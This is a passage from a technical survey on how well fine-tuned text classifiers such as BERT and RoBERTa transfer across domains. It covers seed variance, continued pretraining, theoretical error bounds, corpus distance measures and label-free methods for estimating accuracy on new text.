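Training only the layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets, all except the two that imitate their source most closely. The two-stage method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten, and in the photo experiment it moved the vectors about twenty times less than full fine-tuning did.

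The evidence from text is much weaker. Yang and colleagues tried all three methods with RoBERTa-base on natural language inference. Training only the layer gave low scores both in-domain and across domains. The two-stage method scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning across domains. They suggest that frozen features are less adequate for language tasks, which are more complex.

The theory applies only when the pretrained features already suit the task, so the frozen encoder's poor result doesn't contradict it. RoBERTa's summary vector probably doesn't suit the task, because the model was pretrained to predict hidden words and the front token had no task of its own. But if the first stage finds only a mediocre layer, the second stage also benefits less from starting with it. The two-stage method takes little enough compute to be worth trying on a text classifier, but a gain of seven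 to ten points, like those on images, would be surprising.

### The same model, fine-tuned 100 times

In the linear example, layers that start at 0 and 2 both fit the source perfectly but give 0.79 and 1.82 for the same target text. Something similar happens with BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a language inference corpus, varying only the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples.

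They tested every run on new MNLI examples and on HANS, the test set designed to expose shortcuts. One part of HANS contains sentence pairs that share all their words although the first sentence does not imply the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A classifier that treats shared words as evidence of implication gets such pairs wrong. The accuracies were:

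| Test examples | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, misleading shared words | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93% of the MNLI examples. A user could not have told from the MNLI scores which runs could handle swapped subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one the optimizer finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity (2023)* describes later work that supports this. The runs that did well on the shared-word examples and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss surface, so the loss rises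 on the way from one group to the other.

HANS is an extreme case because its sentences are designed to distinguish two solutions that give the same answers on ordinary text. The spread is smaller on natural corpora, but in Harkare and colleagues' RoBERTa runs it was still several times larger on tweets than on the source domains.

McCoy and colleagues varied both the layer's starting weights and the order of the examples, so it isn't known how much each contributed to the spread. If the starting weights are responsible, training the layer first should make the runs more alike. Repeating the 100 runs with the two-stage method could test this.

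### Why a single run can't rank two models

Suppose that model A scores on average 3 points higher than model B on some target, and that each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. In a comparison of single runs, B scores higher about 24% of the time. When each model's score is averaged over five runs, this falls to 6%. If the standard deviation were 12 points, as on HANS, B would score higher in 43% of comparisons between single runs and 35% of comparisons between averages of five.

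The averages in GLUE-X are more reliable than a score on one task. If each model's score on each of the eight tasks had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors were independent, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. RoBERTa-large's cross-domain lead of 5.8 points over BERT-large would then be too large to attribute to chance, while XLNet-base's half-point lead over BERT-base could easily be due to chance.

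Larger models may need more fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets (2023)* fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase corpus. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With an unlimited supply of test examples, the study estimated that it would be 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Most of the variation between BERT-base runs therefore came from the particular test set, while some BERT-large runs really were worse than others.

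Fine-tuning many times and keeping the best run also has limited benefit. The 15% of BERT-base runs with the highest validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Choosing a run by its source validation score would probably help even less on a new domain, since the 100 runs on MNLI had nearly the same in-domain scores.

### Continued pretraining on unlabelled text

Unlabelled texts from the target domain are usually easy to collect. In continued pretraining, developers further train a model such as RoBERTa to predict hidden words in these texts, then fine-tune it on labelled examples. The encoder can learn the target's vocabulary and style this way, but not its class frequencies or labelling rules, because the texts have no labels.

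Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested two versions with RoBERTa-base. Domain-adaptive pretraining uses a huge collection from the same broad domain, such as 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers. Task-adaptive pretraining uses only the texts of the task's own training set, without their labels. As a control, they also continued pretraining on an unrelated domain. These are average scores over five seeds, in macro F1 except for the two biomedical tasks, which use micro F1:

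| Task | RoBERTa | Unrelated domain | Same domain | Task texts | Domain, then task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical relations (biomedical) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in abstracts (biomedical) | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of citations (computer science) | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Scientific relations (computer science) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
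| Partisan news | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Pretraining on the task's own domain raised scores by 2.8 points on average, but more than half of the total gain came from the citation task, which has only 139 test examples. Without that task, the average gain is 1.4 points. Gains were largest in computer science, whose vocabulary has little in common with RoBERTa's pretraining text, and smallest in news, which that text already covered well.

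Pretraining on an unrelated domain lowered the score on five of the eight tasks and left one unchanged, so more text does not automatically help. The text has to resemble the task. This helps explain why RoBERTa beats BERT, because a large and varied collection is more likely to contain text that resembles the task.

Each of these classifiers was trained and tested on the same corpus, so the gains are in-domain, although the domains were more or less new to RoBERTa. These gains don't show how much continued pretraining would improve a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on tweets. The target drop could even grow if pretraining on tweets helped a classifier trained on labelled tweets more than one trained on Wikipedia comments.

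Gururangan and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa to the texts of one task and fine-tuned it on another task from the same domain. It scored lower than when it was adapted to the second task's own texts, by 2.2 points on chemical relations and 3.3 on citations. Someone who wants to improve a cross-domain score should therefore continue pretraining on target texts, because adapting the encoder only to the source corpus may make it more specialised.

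The unlabelled collection does not need to be large if it is close to the task. With only 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, RoBERTa scored 79.3. Continued pretraining on the 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised this to 82.5, while 27 megabytes of unlabelled sentences from the same corpus as the task raised it to 83.4. For the citation task, the team automatically selected sentences similar to the training examples from computer science papers, and pretraining on these matched pretraining on the whole collection.

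The hate speech results of Antypas and Camacho-Collados come closer to testing a real change of corpus. TimeLMs, a RoBERTa model further pretrained on tweets, scored about one point higher than plain RoBERTa, whether both were trained on the best single corpus or on all of them. Adding labelled tweets from more corpora helped more, raising the score by almost ten points.

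## Predicting the drop from properties of the corpora

Building a full transfer table requires labels for every corpus, and a new target often has none. Researchers have therefore tried to predict how well a classifier will transfer from the distance between the source and target texts, from properties such as corpus size and class balance, or from the classifier's behaviour on unlabelled target texts. Distance predicts the drop fairly well for some tasks and hardly at all for others. The classifier's confidence sometimes predicts its target accuracy well, but no method can detect that the labelling rule has changed without labels.

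### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error rate in a new domain. If ε(h) is the share of texts that classifier h gets wrong, then, apart from a term for sampling noise:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the error on the source. The distance d(S, T) depends on the type of classifier, such as all linear classifiers on word counts. Any two classifiers of that type disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all such pairs. Measuring it requires no labels, and it is unaffected by differences between the domains that classifiers of this type can't detect. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier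 of this type can reach.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that reaches this lowest total. On the target, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ · d higher than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ · d gives the bound.

Concept shift shows why λ matters. Suppose that two corpora contain the same kinds of tweets, but the target annotators would reverse 15% of the source labels. The distance is then zero, so someone who looked only at the distance would expect no drop. But λ is at least 0.15, because any classifier gets each reversed tweet wrong in one domain or the other. A classifier with a source error of 5% may therefore have a target error of 20%.

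Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues say that anyone with enough of them wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible because one list of positive and negative words should work for most products. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, but much less so for hate speech corpora with different annotation guidelines.

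A large distance can also be harmless, because the bound sets only an upper limit on the target error. Film and product reviews differ in vocabulary, yet the BERT model trained on film reviews scored 91.3 on both. The bound also applies to error rates, not to macro F1. A classifier that labels every comment normal can have a low error rate but a poor macro F1.

### Two distances that need no labels

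Jensen-Shannon divergence compares word frequencies. If P and Q are the word distributions of two corpora and M is their average, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

Suppose half the words in book reviews are "great" and half are "plot", while half the words in electronics reviews are "great" and half are "battery". Averaged over the two corpora, "great" has a share of 0.5 and the other two words have 0.25 each. "Great" contributes nothing to the divergence because its share is the same in both corpora. "Plot" contributes ½ · 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.25, and so does "battery", so the divergence is 0.5. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical corpora to 1 for corpora with no words in common.

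The other distance comes from a domain classifier, which learns to tell source texts from target texts. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of both, the distance is:

d = 2 · (1 − 2e)

The proxy A-distance is 0 if a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart can only guess, and 2 if it is always right. Ben-David and colleagues used it because the distance in their bound is too hard to compute. It can only underestimate that distance, so putting it into the bound doesn't give a guaranteed limit on the error in the new domain.

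The bound was tested with linear classifiers on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance alone pushed the bound above 50%, the error rate of random guessing, so its numerical value was useless. The distance still ranked the sources correctly, as more distant sources led to higher errors on clothing reviews.

The theory can also be used to estimate when source data stops being worth using. For a model with 1,601 adjustable weights and a distance typical of these reviews, training on the target alone is better by the bound once about 3,130 labelled target texts are available, however large the source corpus is. That figure would not apply to a transformer with 110 million weights, but in the experiments source data also became less useful as target data grew.

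Both distances are the same whichever corpus is the source, so they can't explain why DistilBERT's target drop in macro F1 for classifying moral language was about 32 points from Twitter to Reddit and only 17 from Reddit to Twitter.

### How closely distance tracks the drop

Calderon and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for every pair of domains in their benchmark, using the 10,000 most frequent words without function words such as "the". For each model, they then computed the rank correlation between divergence and drop, which depends only on the order of the values. These are averages over the fine-tuned models:

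| | Sentiment | Language inference | Aspect-based sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Average drop, in points | 3.5 | 2.7 | 23.0 |
| Correlation of divergence with target drop | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of divergence with source drop | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

Divergence predicts the target drop better than the source drop in all three tasks. This makes sense because the source drop also includes the difference in difficulty between the two domains, which doesn't depend on how similar their words are.

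The correlation of 0.73 for sentiment may be largely due to one domain. Five of the six domains are Amazon product categories, and the sixth is airline reviews, which are the source or target in 10 of the 30 moves. If those ten moves had the largest divergences and the largest drops, the rank correlation would be about 0.67 even if divergence did not predict the drop among the Amazon categories.

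Language inference has the highest divergence of the three tasks and the smallest drop. Its labels depend on how two sentences relate, so a change of vocabulary probably matters less. Similar divergences can therefore go with very different drops. A divergence of 0.3 went with a drop of about 3 points in one task, while a slightly lower divergence went with a drop of 23 points in another. For prompted language models, the correlation between divergence and the target drop was below 0.2 in all three tasks, as one would expect when the drops are small.

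Calderon and colleagues conclude that predicting a cross-domain score requires some knowledge of how hard the target domain is, for example from a sample of labelled target texts. Even that may not be enough, because for aspect-based sentiment, the target's in-domain score had a correlation of only 0.10 with the cross-domain score.

### Distance for each text

A single distance between two corpora hides the fact that some target texts resemble the source and others don't. Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum (2024), in *Depth F1*, proposed a metric that gives more weight to the unfamiliar ones. An encoder turns every text into a vector, and each target text gets a depth:

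depth(t) = 2 − average cosine distance between t and the source texts

A text with high depth is typical of the source. The source text with the greatest depth, s₀, serves as the reference point, and the weight of a target text is:

w(t) = [depth(s₀) − depth(t)] / Σ [depth(s₀) − depth(t′)], summed over all target texts t′

Depth F1 is F1 with each text counted as w(t) instead of 1 among the true positives, false positives and false negatives. In one example, the source is phone reviews and the target is baby product reviews. A review praising protective covers has a depth of 1.23, and one about a child's bowl has a depth of 0.94. If the reference text had a depth of 1.30, the bowl review would count about five times as much as the covers review (0.36 against 0.07). A stricter version first removes a chosen percentage of the most familiar target texts.

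To show what ordinary F1 can miss, Seegmiller and colleagues simulated two classifiers. One was right 83% of the time on any text, while the other was right 95% of the time on the most familiar texts and less often on less familiar ones. The second classifier had the higher F1 score (0.833 against 0.822) but the lower Depth F1 score (0.809 against 0.829). The weights alone made only a small difference. Removing the more familiar half of the texts showed the second classifier's weakness more clearly, lowering its score to 0.744.

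They then tested four real systems on eight pairings of domains, four for sentiment and four for language inference. Scores often fell as they removed the familiar texts, for both fine-tuned and prompted models. On Yelp reviews, a language model prompted with the most similar source reviews lost much of its score, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large stayed roughly level. On film reviews, the simplest system did slightly better on the least familiar tenth of the reviews.

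These results support the idea that distance predicts errors within a corpus. But like a source drop, they don't include a comparison with a model trained on the target, so unfamiliar texts may be harder for any model. Each target also had only 1,000 texts, so the least familiar tenth contains 100, and an accuracy of 60% on 100 texts has a margin of error of about ten points. Depth F1 can help diagnose a drop, but it can't forecast one because it requires target labels.

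### A forest fitted to 1,698 classifiers

Distance leaves out most of what differs between abuse corpora, including their labels. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner compared the classes of six corpora in 2020. In 2021 they tried to cover more of these differences in a study of how well abuse classifiers generalise to other corpora. They trained 1,698 classifiers with different algorithms, corpora and settings, according to Jin and colleagues. *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 study used nine public corpora, reduced the labels to two classes, and compared BERT and its compact variant ALBERT with two simpler kinds of classifier.

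Fortuna and her co-authors then fitted a random forest to predict how well each classifier would generalise from features of its corpus and model. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and researchers can rank the features by how much they help the prediction. The main findings were:

- **In-domain score.** A classifier had to do well on its own corpus before it could do well on others.
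- **Class definitions.** Inconsistent definitions made transfer worse. Khurana and colleagues likewise describe the nature of the categories as decisive.
- **Model.** Transformers generalised better than the simpler classifiers in most cases.

None of these three accounts of the study lists corpus size or class balance among the decisive features. For size, this fits the controlled experiments on subsampled corpora, where cross-domain scores soon levelled off. Balance may still have an effect, since a forest can give a feature little importance when a related feature carries the same information.

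The finding about in-domain scores seems to contradict Calderon and colleagues, who found that a source's in-domain score was a poor predictor of the cross-domain score, but the two studies make different comparisons. Fortuna's classifiers ranged from simple word-based models to BERT, so a high in-domain score partly reflected a better model, and better models score higher in other domains too. Calderon and colleagues calculated their correlations separately for each model, so a high in-domain score mostly meant that the source was easy. In-domain scores can therefore help in choosing between models, but not in choosing between training corpora.

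### Near-perfect scores across nine corpora

Nasir and colleagues ran their own regression and reached a different conclusion, that label imbalance mattered more than corpus size or in-domain score. They passed texts through LLaMA-7B or Vicuna-7B, two open language models, and trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors, using 2,000 examples from one corpus at a time. The best classifier for each target corpus had a cross-corpus F1 between 0.95 and 1.00.

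Scores this high are implausible. The corpora follow different labelling rules, and even annotators working under one set of guidelines disagree about hate speech in far more than 1% of cases. One clear problem is that the fine-tuned versions of the language models had already trained on 1,000 labelled examples from each of the nine corpora, so their scores on a "new" corpus are not cross-domain scores. For the smallest corpus, with 2,995 texts, those examples made up a third of the test set.

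This can't be the whole explanation, because the versions without fine-tuning also had in-domain scores close to 1. Those tests included the 2,000 training examples, and Nasir and colleagues suspect that some of the corpora were in the language models' pretraining data. The input format may also have raised the scores. It has separate fields for the instruction, the text and the output, which is the label. If the label was present when the language model computed the vectors, the small classifier only had to recover it from them. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers found the results too good to be true, and report that software changes kept them from reproducing the results within three months.

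The regression would be hard to interpret even with sound scores. These are the corpora, with the share of hateful texts:

| Corpus | Platform | Texts | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICWSM | YouTube, Facebook | 3,221 | 73% |
| Gab | Gab | 32,010 | 46% |
| Reddit | Reddit | 16,982 | 31% |
| HASOC | Twitter, Facebook | 4,734 | 24% |
| OLID | Twitter | 9,914 | 11% |
| SOLID, extended | Twitter | 3,337 | 10% |
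| Founta | Twitter | 58,812 | 8% |
| SOLID, SemEval | Twitter | 2,995 | 6% |
| Toraman | Twitter | 89,236 | 2% |

Gab was the best training corpus for most targets. It is also the most evenly balanced corpus and the only one from its platform, so its success could be due to either property or to something else about it. Training on YouTube comments seemed to lower scores, but the only corpus with YouTube comments is also the only one with a hateful majority. Because every small classifier was trained on 2,000 examples, the regression can't measure the effect of a larger training set.

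### Why such regressions are fragile

Nine corpora give 72 ordered pairs, which looks like a lot of data. But a property of the source, such as its class balance, takes only nine values, and the eight scores from one source share all of that corpus's other peculiarities. If n is the number of scores, m the number per source and r the correlation between two scores from the same source, the scores are worth about as much as

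n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, 72 scores are worth 16. Spreading 1,698 classifiers over nine sources raises this only to 18. Training more classifiers on the same corpora makes each corpus's average more precise, but it doesn't help to separate the effect of balance from everything else that distinguishes those corpora.

Chance findings are also likely. If ten unrelated properties of nine corpora are each compared with the average transfer score, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has a correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67. The properties also vary together. In the table above, for example, the two largest corpora are among those with the least hate.

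A better model would give every corpus its own term:

target drop (S→T) = μ + a_S + b_T + β₁ · distance + β₂ · share of labels reversed + … + noise

Here μ is the average drop, a_S accounts for how unusually good a corpus is as a source, and b_T for how unusually difficult it is as a target. Treating a_S and b_T as random draws makes it possible to estimate the effects of measured properties without understating the uncertainty. The share of labels reversed should come from relabelling a sample, since class names are a poor guide to labelling rules.

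Some differences between corpora are better removed before fitting the model. Yoder and colleagues resampled all their hate speech corpora to 30% hateful texts for this reason, and researchers can equalise training size in the same way. Several runs per pair would show how much of the remaining variation is noise. To test the model's predictions, researchers should hold out every pair that involves a given corpus. If they hold out random pairs instead, the model will already have been fitted to other pairs that include the same corpora. This requires dozens of corpora, several times as many as any of these studies used.

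### Estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence

Another approach uses the classifier's behaviour on unlabelled target texts instead of properties of the corpora. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on held-out source texts. The method finds the level that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 90% of those texts, say 0.72. If its confidence exceeds 0.72 on only 76% of the target texts, the estimated target accuracy is 76%.

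They compared it with simpler estimates, using DistilBERT on two text datasets with natural shifts and recalibrating all confidences on the source first. The table gives the average absolute error in points:

| Estimate of target accuracy | Amazon reviews | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Share of texts on which two copies of the model agree | 17.9 | 16.7 |
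| Average thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate on both datasets. The Amazon shift was apparently easy, since plain average confidence did nearly as well. On CivilComments, an error of 7 points is as large as many of the drops one would want to detect.

Thresholded confidence is appealing partly because it can estimate accuracy correctly even when a classifier relies on some kinds of shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear classifier, the estimate stays correct when a shortcut becomes weaker or even reverses in the target. But if strong evidence from the content itself also becomes rarer, the method overestimates accuracy. In image tests, it did worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, and on one dataset of living things its average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points. The shift is similar when a hate speech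 classifier is applied to attacks on a group missing from its training corpus.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between two copies did badly in the comparison above, although the idea has some support. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a finding that when two copies of a network differ only in their random choices, the share of source texts or images on which they agree roughly equals their accuracy. Fine-tuned encoders seem to agree too often for this to work, because copies that start from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, two copies gave the same answer on 93% of the language inference examples, but their accuracy was 84%.

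A more elaborate method corrects for this by comparing agreement in the two domains. Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 95% of source texts and 85% of target texts, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through these points is:

target agreement = 2 · source agreement − 105

If accuracy follows the same line as agreement, a model with 88% source accuracy has 71% target accuracy. In practice, the method uses many pairs of models and first transforms the percentages to make the relation closer to linear. It depends on agreement falling in the new domain the same way accuracy does.

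*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested how to fine-tune the copies so that this holds. Giving each copy different random starting weights in the classification layer worked best. Changing only the order or selection of the training examples left the copies agreeing too much on the target, which makes the estimates too optimistic. For a small language model that moved between two language inference corpora, MNLI and SNLI, the estimates were off by 11.7% of the true accuracy with random starting weights (7 points at a true accuracy of 60%) and by about 15.5% with the other two methods. Errors for question answering were smaller, at 3.5% and 6.3% on two targets.

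On a set of medical images where source and target accuracy were unrelated, source and target agreement were unrelated too, which would warn a user of the method not to trust the line. This warning may not always work. Theory predicts that agreement and accuracy will diverge when the ratio of rare to common features changes, and the survey describes an image experiment that made this change.

### What unlabelled texts cannot reveal

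Garg and colleagues proved that these failures are unavoidable, because labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine target accuracy only if a further assumption fixes the probability of each label given a text. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. Under pure concept shift, for example, every estimate stays the same however far accuracy falls.

Even a correct estimate of accuracy may not determine macro F1. In the earlier example, a classifier gives 140 of 1,000 comments a 0.9 probability of being toxic and the rest a probability of 0.1. Its accuracy is 90% under both label shift and covariate shift, but its macro F1 is 0.71 under label shift, where 5% of the comments are toxic, and 0.83 under covariate shift, where 21% are toxic.

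A small labelled sample has none of these problems. If the true accuracy is 80%, about 20 randomly chosen labelled texts estimate it with an average error of 7 points, the same as thresholded confidence on CivilComments. Matching thresholded confidence's error of 1.6 points on the Amazon reviews would take about 400 texts. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for monitoring a classifier continuously, where a sudden fall in the estimate is a reason to label a new sample.
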